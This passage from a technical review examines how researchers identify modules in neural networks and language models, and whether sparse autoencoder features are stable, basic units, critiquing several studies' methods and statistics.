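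Holding the input fixed does not solve this problem, because the input determines every activation in an ordinary network. Once the input is known, *B* provides no further information about *C*, and the same is true for every pair of neurons, including those that do communicate. This measure misses the information that a computation provides by making explicit what was only implicit in the input. If someone tells you the prime factors of a large number, you learn something, even though the number alone determines them.

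The proposal was to break the link between *B* and the input. First, run the network normally and record how often *B* takes each value. Then run it again while setting *B* to values drawn at random with those frequencies, and see how *C* responds. Writing do(*b*) for the act of setting *B* to *b*, the information exchanged is

Σ P(*b*) P(*c* | do(*b*)) log₂ [ P(*c* | do(*b*)) / P(*c*) ]

Suppose the input is a fair coin toss. In one network, *B* and *C* each copy the input. In another, *B* copies the input and *C* copies *B*. The ordinary mutual information between *B* and *C* is one bit in both networks. Intervening on *B* does not affect *C* in the first network, so the exchange is zero. In the second, *C* still copies *B*, so the exchange is one bit.

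However, the formula still fails if *C* checks whether *B*, a copy of the input, differs from the input. In normal runs, *C* is always 0. Setting *B* at random makes *C* equal to 1 half of the time, and because that outcome has a probability of zero in normal runs, the formula gives infinity. Taking P(*c*) from the altered runs instead gives zero, although *C* depends on *B*. A working version would have to consider each input separately.

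To get modules from this, the team suggested comparing many ways of dividing a network in two, correcting for very small groups, and choosing the division with the least exchange. The network's modularity would be the average exchange over all divisions, divided by that minimum. They had tried the measure only on a coin-toss thought experiment, didn't know which values to set *B* to, and were starting to doubt that modules should be groups of neurons at all.

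### Finding the weights behind a chosen function

A slightly older method starts from a function and looks for the part of the network responsible for it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for weights instead of neurons, reasoning that two functions can share a neuron without sharing the weights that compute them.

In one study, researchers trained a network on a full task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask on one part of the task. The mask keeps or deletes each weight, and a penalty pushes the mask to delete weights that this part doesn't need. The mask can't rescale weights, because rescaling could make the network compute something else. The remaining weights are the module for that part of the task.

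In the researchers' simplest test of reuse, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The researchers presented the pairs separately where necessary so that one adder could serve both, but the networks learned two separate adders. In a feedforward network, keeping only the weights in the mask for the first pair left accuracy on that pair at 100% but reduced accuracy on the second to 1%, which is chance. Deleting only those weights left accuracy at 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second.

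The deletion test is important because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. The chosen weights might be able to add even if the full network adds in some other way. The damage from deleting them shows that the full network depended on them.

Csordás and colleagues studied a network that had to add or multiply the same inputs, depending on an instruction. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on whether functions use the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions are. A functional criterion may therefore identify two separate units in one network that both do addition.

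### When the researcher sets the number of modules

Masks require a researcher to name the functions in advance. To try to avoid this, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to each text in a large set, then sorted neurons and texts into matching groups at the same time. Their algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever group most improves a score. The score is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own group, multiplied by a term that rewards groups of equal size.

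The groups look sensible. With 10 modules, one seems to be for algorithmic programming and another for writing. With 20, programming splits into modules including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and systems, and writing splits into creative, formal and professional modules. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions inside the model.

But the researchers chose the number of modules (5, 10, 15 or 20), and the algorithm must put every neuron in exactly one. The score can't be used to determine the right number either. Doubling the number of equal groups halves the number of neurons and texts in each, which cuts the balance term to a quarter by arithmetic alone. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 145 with 5 modules to 36 with 10, almost exactly a quarter. The study therefore shows that neurons have different preferences and can be sorted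 by topic into broader or narrower groups. It doesn't show that the model has 10 parts as broad as writing rather than 20 smaller ones, or that any neuron belongs to only one part.

### Four kinds of task in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for separate functions in large models. Neuroscientists have found partly separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks to look for the same division in six models with 24B to 123B parameters.

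Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each neuron in the MLP blocks, the researchers computed

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron would favour the original answer over the alternative. The product estimates what would happen if they swapped the neuron's activation for its value on the other prompt. A neuron scores highly only if it registers the difference between the prompts and also affects the answer, so the measure combines upstream and downstream similarity.

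For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. While the model did one task, they also replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with the values from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9% when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5% when they didn't.

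| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy loss, same domain | Accuracy loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The difference in overlap was statistically significant in every domain and model. The difference in accuracy loss was significant in every domain except social reasoning.

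In a model with two million MLP neurons, each task would have 2,000 top neurons. Two tasks in the same domain would share about 457 of them (an overlap of 12.9%), and two tasks in different domains would share about 117 (3.0%). Two random sets of the same size would share about 2.

Tasks in the same domain share many more top neurons than tasks in different domains. But even within a domain, more than three-quarters of one task's top neurons are missing from another's, and tasks in different domains share far more than expected by chance. An average over pairs also can't show whether all physical reasoning tasks rely on one common core or each pair shares different neurons. The figures support a graded similarity between tasks, but they don't justify treating a set of neurons as a separate physical reasoning module.

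The contrast also depends on how many of the top-ranked neurons are counted. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but 2.1 times for the top 1% and 1.4 times for the top 5%. Some of this decline is inevitable because larger sets overlap more anyway. Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by overlap. The clusters largely matched the four domains, but the researchers had set the number of clusters to four.

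Similar caution applies to the accuracy losses, because values from the alternative prompt favour the wrong answer and so do more harm than removing the neurons would. When Han and colleagues set the neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss was 6.2% within formal reasoning and 3.7% within physical reasoning, compared with 32.9% and 14.9% with the misleading values. Losses in other domains stayed around 1% or less, so the effect is still selective, but a model can do most of its arithmetic and logic without these neurons.

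To test whether the pattern comes from the tasks instead of the models, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that can do the language tasks but almost none of the others. Overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across them. The difference was statistically significant, but by their measure of effect size it was smaller than in any of the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57. They conclude that the full pattern appears only in models that can solve the tasks.

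That is useful evidence, but GPT-2 isn't a clean control. It usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair, so on the reasoning tasks the method had little successful computation to locate. GPT-2 also differs from a model 200 times its size in many ways besides the ability to solve the tasks, and the comparison can't separate that ability from the other differences.

They also tested whether similar wording could explain the result. Clustering the tasks by the meaning of their prompts recovered the four domains much less well, with a best agreement score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neurons, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But these checks cover only the prompts, not the answers. The researchers measured attribution at the last position before the answer. Neurons that help choose between numbers, or between singular and plural verbs, could make tasks look alike there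 because the tasks call for the same kind of word.

### School subjects and languages in three smaller models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found separate groups of neurons for some domains but not others. They examined all 939,008 MLP neurons in three models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. They used two sets of domains, one academic (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and the other made up of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

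They defined a neuron's share for a domain as its average absolute activation on that domain divided by the sum of its averages on all four domains. A neuron with no preference has a 25% share for each. A neuron with averages of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a 60% share for the first domain, and 60% was their threshold for a strong preference.

No neuron had a share above 60% for any academic subject, and 99% of neurons had no share above about 39%. Yet a simple linear classifier identified the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the threshold, depending on the model.

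A classifier can read the subject even when no neuron specialises in it. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each respond slightly more to biology than to history, by a tenth of a standard deviation, with independent noise. Adding up their responses gives a difference of about 3.2 standard deviations, enough to identify the subject about 94% of the time. Removing any twenty of them would barely reduce that accuracy. Information can therefore be easy to decode from a network that has no part whose removal would eliminate it.

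Armstrong and colleagues set the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for a domain to zero, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage done by removing the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, nearly all the damage fell on the targeted domain. Average damage there was 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats (a logarithmic unit of how badly a model predicts text) in the three models, while average damage to the other domains was close to zero. An increase of 3.37 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about one twenty-ninth of its former probability. Removing the Chinese neurons from the 7B model did 8.58 nats of damage on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

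Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage as flat across academic subjects, but their figures show some selectivity. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others, depending on the model. They state that the ratio between the two drops never exceeded 2.4, yet these averages imply a ratio of at least 3.9 in one model. The contrast with languages is still very large.

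They also report that the language groups have almost no neurons in common. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a neuron's shares must add up to 100%, so a high share for Spanish leaves little for Chinese. The subject groups also hardly overlapped, even though they weren't cleanly separable.

Even the language groups weren't confined to one function. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on English mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. In the 3B model, removing the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10 points. The damage looks confined to one domain partly because the main test included no mathematics.

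Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese, Spanish and code use largely different tokens, so training on one mostly adjusts different parameters from training on another. Biology and physics questions, by contrast, share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training data. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, so many of them may simply help produce words in those languages.

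### How both results can be true

Han and colleagues appear to have found separate neurons for different kinds of thinking, while Armstrong and colleagues appear to have found that neurons separate only by language. These results don't contradict each other, for several reasons.

The most important difference is how each team chose its neurons. A neuron could be equally active on every subject while its exact value encodes the last digit of a sum. Its share would be 25% for each subject, so Armstrong and colleagues would not select it, but its attribution on addition would be high. Conversely, a neuron that is active throughout Chinese text and silent elsewhere has a high share for Chinese, but its attribution is exactly zero if its activation is the same for both prompts in a pair. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient-based method might find other neurons.

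The domains also differ between studies. Han and colleagues use "language" mostly to mean English grammar and word forms, while Armstrong and colleagues use it to mean which language a text is in. The academic subjects are all multiple-choice questions in English, and answering one about biology may take much the same steps as answering one about history. Checking a verb's ending and multiplying two numbers presumably have less in common. The studies agree where they overlap. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code tasks share many neurons, which fits the finding that removing code neurons damages mathematics.

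Armstrong and colleagues also removed a fraction of neurons 20 times as large as Han and colleagues did. When Han and colleagues selected more neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio of damage within domains to damage across them fell from about 9 to 4.7 for the top 1% and 2.6 for the top 5%. The two results are therefore closer at similar set sizes.

Model size may matter too, since the largest model that Armstrong and colleagues tested is less than a third the size of the smallest in the other study. But separation did not increase steadily with size across the six larger models. Applying both ways of choosing neurons to the same model and tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method, but neither team did this.

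Both methods also tend to leave out neurons that every task needs. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for these neurons directly in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, counting each channel of the attention and MLP matrices as a neuron. They selected the neurons that were among the most active on each of four prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct there were 90, or 0.0072% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced the model's score to zero on tests of all four abilities, while removing 90 random neurons barely changed it. One of the tests was multiple choice, where guessing would score about 25%, so the model had stopped giving usable answers.

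These neurons are strongly active and vary little between tokens, so their activations will usually differ little between two similar prompts, which makes their attribution small. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation because removing them damages performance in every domain. The groups in both studies are therefore separate only in a limited sense. Damaging one group may leave the others working, but none is likely to work without the neurons they share.

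## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders basic units?

Grouping neurons works poorly if a layer represents its features as directions that each involve many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find those directions, and it has become a central tool for dividing up a language model's activations. The directions it finds often make sense to people, but they depend on the size of the dictionary, the sparsity the researcher chooses, and the random initialization.

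### How an SAE divides an activation

An SAE is a small network with two steps. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *f* that consists mostly of zeros. The decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of *x*, written x̂:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *e*)

x̂ = *Df* + *b*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices, *e* and *b* are constant vectors, and σ is a nonlinear function. Each entry of *f* is a latent, and each column of *D* is a dictionary vector. The approximation is *b* plus the sum of the dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Under this criterion, the units are the dictionary vectors that rebuild activations accurately with the fewest latents active at a time.

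Training adjusts the matrices and constants to lower the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. *S*(*f*) is a penalty on descriptions that aren't sparse, usually the sum of the latents' activations (an L1 penalty), and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size, the level of sparsity and the function σ. The common versions differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

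- A ReLU SAE uses an ordinary ReLU and relies on the L1 penalty.
- A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest values for each input and needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of *K* per input over a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets everything below it to zero.
- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, so that a small part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation by itself.

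Researchers usually fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1. Otherwise training could reduce an L1 penalty by making the vectors longer and the activations smaller. The same freedom of scale causes problems when researchers cluster raw weights.

A sparsity penalty can lead a sparse autoencoder to learn the wrong units. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, and there are three of each. "Blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape needs two active latents, each with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A dictionary with a latent for "blue square" needs only that one, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the second has the lower loss. If the dictionary is large enough, training will tend to produce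 nine latents for the combinations instead of six for the colours and shapes, even though the network handles colour and shape independently.

### When is a sparse description unique?

Even with a fixed dictionary, one activation can have several sparse descriptions. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also about 1.41 times the third. Its description is unique only if the limit is one active latent.

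Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, base their definition of a unit on a classical guarantee of uniqueness. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two dictionary vectors, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. If an activation is a sum of at most *K* dictionary vectors, no other sum of *K* or fewer gives the same activation, provided that

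μ < 1/(2*K* − 1)

To see why, suppose two different descriptions gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2*K* vectors that adds up to zero. Take the vector whose coefficient is largest, with size *c*. The other vectors, at most 2*K* − 1 of them, must cancel it, but each contributes at most μ*c* along that vector's direction. This is possible only if μ is at least 1/(2*K* − 1). In the plane, μ is 0.71, which is below the limit of 1 for *K* = 1 but above the limit of 1/3 for *K* = 2.

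Large dictionaries can meet this condition only for small *K*, because many vectors in a limited space have to overlap. The Welch bound states that μ is at least √((*N* − *d*)/(*d*(*N* − 1))) for *N* vectors in *d* dimensions. One of the public SAEs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection has 16,384 latents for the 2,304-dimensional activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Its μ is therefore at least 0.019, so the guarantee reaches *K* = 26 at best, while an average of 43.4 latents are active at once. Even *K* = 26 is optimistic, because the same number of randomly chosen directions would have a largest overlap of about 0.12, which lowers the guarantee to *K* = 4.

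The condition guarantees unique descriptions, but a dictionary that fails it can still give them. If 16,384 vectors have no special alignments, any 2,304 of them are linearly independent, and descriptions remain unique up to *K* = 1,152. However, finding the unique description may be computationally infeasible. An SAE also reconstructs activations only approximately, so several descriptions may fit about equally well.

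The guarantee also assumes a given dictionary, so it doesn't rule out a second one that describes the same activations just as sparsely with different vectors. To decide whether the dictionary vectors are basic units, researchers need to know whether other settings or training runs would also produce them.

### Larger dictionaries find new units and divide old ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) require a set of basic units to be unique, complete and made up of units that can't be broken into smaller parts. They tested the last two requirements mainly on eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

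To find out what small dictionaries leave out, Leask and colleagues took latents from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, adding it lowers the reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE already has that information, adding the latent counts it twice and raises the error. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to lower the error, so they classed these latents as new. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure" and has a cosine of only about 0.3 with the nearest vectors in the 768-latent dictionary.

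The remaining latents were variants of ones that the smaller SAE already had. Some came from splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. In an early example from researchers at Anthropic, a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three latents in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

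To test whether latents break into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of an existing one. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each vector. It rebuilt the vector for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's vectors closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

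The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, so these decompositions leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. They also describe how the vectors are arranged, not how the network computes with them. A network could treat Einstein as a single item and still place his vector near those of other scientists because similar words tend to follow their names. But if the vectors of a large SAE are sums of vectors that a small SAE finds directly, sparse reconstruction alone can't determine which set is basic.

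Larger dictionaries also produce latents with odd exceptions. Suppose a network represents "lion" as the sum of a direction for words that start with L and a direction for the animal. An SAE could represent this with two latents, but it needs only one if the "lion" latent's vector includes the L direction. Training for sparsity therefore tends to leave the L latent inactive on "lion", although it responds to most other words that start with L. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies this effect, called absorption, in the Gemma Scope SAEs. The study trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from one latent, then two, and so on. Performance jumped with a second latent for L, which showed that the SAE had split the letter between latents, but hardly changed for N. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, and sparser ones also had more splitting.

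Absorption can make a latent unreliable as a monitor. A researcher who looked at typical examples would label the latent "starts with L" and have no reason to expect it to miss "lion". A latent that seems to detect requests for malware could similarly miss requests for particular kinds of malware.

### The same data with a different random seed

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of one MLP block in Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, they matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using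 the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. With seven more seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, but rose with longer training.

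Some of the latents that other runs missed are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting its activity. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.10. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but a good description doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

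Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, obtained higher figures by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent in one SAE had a match in about 75% of the other 95, where a match is a dictionary vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. These results don't conflict with Paulo and Belrose's, because the matching standard is looser (it ignores the encoder) and the dictionaries are smaller. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than 50% of latents survive a change of seed.

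Latents that rarely recurred also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for latents that nearly always recurred, and they responded more often to surface patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Instability is therefore less of a problem for describing most of what a layer represents than for building a monitor that has to catch something rare.

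The unstable latents of different SAEs also occupied much the same region of activation space, which suggests that the runs produced different axes for the same region. This would happen if a feature filled a plane or a curve instead of a single direction, since a plane has no preferred pair of axes. But the agreement is coarse, and the region is far too large to be a basic unit, because its effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

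Some newer designs are meant to make the dictionary more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues describe one that ties dictionary vectors to typical data points, another that controls how often groups of latents are active, and another that orders the latents so that the first ones must reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own. They also built an SAE by pooling latents from several runs, keeping the most reproducible ones and training briefly again. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs agree less across seeds than the older ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

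Greater agreement between training runs is necessary for finding basic units, because if separate runs disagree, recovery of any true set of features must be poor (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). But agreement isn't enough, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would agree perfectly across runs. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, so similarities between its dictionaries for different layers may come partly from the shared seed.

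### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two tests of whether SAEs recover anything beyond what a random dictionary would provide. In the first, they used synthetic activations so that they would know the true features. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and generated activations that each contained about 20 of them. They then gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents.

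When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE then recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most frequent ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right vectors.

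The TopK result also shows that the uniqueness condition is sufficient but not necessary. For 3,200 vectors in 100 dimensions, the condition can guarantee uniqueness only up to *K* = 5, yet an SAE with 20 active latents found nearly all the vectors. This may not extend to real networks, because the invented features occurred independently, while real features often occur together.

For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They froze the decoder in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, they trained the decoder but kept each vector's cosine similarity with its starting vector at 0.8 or higher. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with about 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds. "Detection" is how accurately the single best latent identifies a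 concept, such as a text's language, where guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures how well swapping latents changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
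| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to describe what activated each latent, then tested whether the description predicted the latent's activity on other texts. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one whose decoder was kept near its random starting point scored 0.88. They conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs and that current benchmarks can't be used to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

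"Match" is too strong a word for how these SAEs compare with trained ones. The paper's headline comparison takes its detection score from the SAE with a fixed decoder and its editing score from one whose decoder could change slightly, and neither version achieves both scores. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds each, some of the remaining comparisons may have been too small to reveal a difference.

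The version that came closest is also only partly random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting position can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction learned from the data. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows substantial learning. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, the cosine with the learned direction can be at most 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.68 and the detection score to 0.64, which are still close to the trained SAE's scores.

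A detection score of 0.69 is little evidence that an SAE has found units if a dictionary of fixed random vectors achieves the same score. The SAE has to beat such a dictionary by a clear margin, because among 73,728 latents, some will track almost any concept by chance.

The experiments also suggest why dictionaries differ between seeds. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 (its final value was 0.86), but most of its dictionary vectors had hardly moved from their random starting directions. If vectors generally stay near where they began, different seeds will produce different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

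### Representational atoms

Hu and colleagues make the strongest recent case that SAEs can find basic units. They argue that the field had no definition of a unit to judge a dictionary against, and they provide one. Under their definition, vectors are representational atoms if every activation is a sum of a few of them and the vectors overlap little with one another. They use two scores to measure how closely a dictionary meets this definition.

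The first, fidelity, is the share of variance in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. The second, stability, relaxes the condition μ < 1/(2*K* − 1). It ignores the most extreme cases and asks how large a fraction *q* of cases can satisfy the condition. Let μ_q be the overlap that a fraction *q* of vector pairs don't exceed, and *K*_q the number of active latents that a fraction *q* of activations don't exceed. Stability is the largest *q* for which

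μ_q < 1/(2*K*_q − 1)

They also replace the ordinary cosine with a measure of overlap based on *d*ᵢᵀ(*DD*ᵀ)⁻¹*d*ⱼ, where *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are two vectors in the dictionary *D*. Rotating or stretching the activation space along with the dictionary does not change this measure, nor should it, because the next layer's weights can compensate for such changes. However, stretching does affect SAE training because it changes the squared error.

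Their SAE, called BiJumpReLU, gives each latent a positive and a negative threshold and keeps any value beyond either one. They tested it on language models and image generators. In all eight combinations of model and dataset it had the highest average on both scores, with stability above 98%. The results for Gemma 2 2B on text from Wikipedia were these:

| SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
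| Gemma Scope, 16,384 latents | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| TopK, *K* = 50 | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Dictionaries with higher stability also had more coherent latents, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE.

"Stability" here is a property of a single dictionary, so a high score doesn't show that a second run would find the same vectors. Two dictionaries can both score perfectly without having a vector in common. For example, the coordinate axes of the residual stream reconstruct every activation exactly and don't overlap, so they score 100% for both fidelity and stability. Any rotation of those axes scores the same, so even arbitrary coordinates can get perfect scores. Hu and colleagues don't describe comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds, as Paulo and Belrose did for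 other SAEs.

A high stability score doesn't guarantee unique descriptions either. The theorem applies to the largest overlap between any two vectors, but the score excludes the largest overlaps. A dictionary of 221,184 vectors has about 24 billion pairs, so a score of 99.8% leaves roughly 50 million pairs that may overlap too much.

Stability also depends heavily on how many latents are active. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would score about 37% with *K* = 50 and 78% with *K* = 20. The trained TopK SAEs scored 39% and 85%, so most of their stability comes from *K*. A random dictionary would reach 99.8% if nearly every activation used eight latents or fewer. But it would reconstruct the activations very badly, so high stability and high fidelity together are more impressive than either alone.

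Even that combination could result from memorization. Hu and colleagues trained these SAEs on 300,000 activations per layer with about 221,000 latents, nearly three latents for every four activations. A dictionary that stored each activation as its own vector would need only one active latent at a time and would score 100% on both measures without finding any structure. The SAEs may not have done this, but ruling it out would require scores on activations kept out of training, which Hu and colleagues don't report. The coherence ratings don't rule it out either, because a latent that responded to a single input would automatically receive a perfect rating.

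The same problem affects Hu and colleagues' comparison with human concepts. They used HowNet, a database that describes word meanings with about 2,000 basic components. In Gemma 2 2B, the best single latent for each component matched it with an average F1 score of 0.31, and combinations of about 62 latents reached 0.81. They infer that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. But the SAEs had about 147,000 latents for 123,000 words and phrases, and the search joined sets of words that were each at least half correct. Joining enough small sets of this kind will cover most concepts whether or not the network builds them that way.

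They also prove that if the atoms exist and overlap little enough, some choice of weights lets an SAE with thresholds reproduce the activations exactly, with the atoms as its dictionary. The proof assumes that each atom's product with itself is 1 under their measure, but these products must add up to the number of dimensions, so with 221,184 atoms in 2,304 dimensions they average 1/96. A different scaling of the encoder might repair the proof, but the theorem still wouldn't show that training finds those weights.

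### Scores that count every latent equally

Most evaluations judge a dictionary by averaging over its latents, often a small random sample of them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this hides problems in the latents that matter most. They start from what they think a set of units is for, which is to explain a model's behaviour in terms of meaningful parts. From this they derive five requirements:

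- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- Every relevant concept has a latent.
- Each latent stands for one concept.
- No latent goes unused.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input. If three latents have values of 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 60%. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and more than 30% in some SAEs. Ten latents are 0.06% of a dictionary of 16,384, so a random sample of 200 would probably contain none of them.

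Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the most dominant latents, those that contribute most to reconstruction, were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. An SAE can therefore receive a good average score even if its dominant latents respond to several unrelated things. Making SAEs sparser may not help, since among those trained on GPT-2, greater sparsity went with greater dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and SAE type. Zhang and Wang ask whether a stronger sparsity constraint separates finer units or mostly suppresses minor latents and makes reconstruction rely more on the dominant ones.

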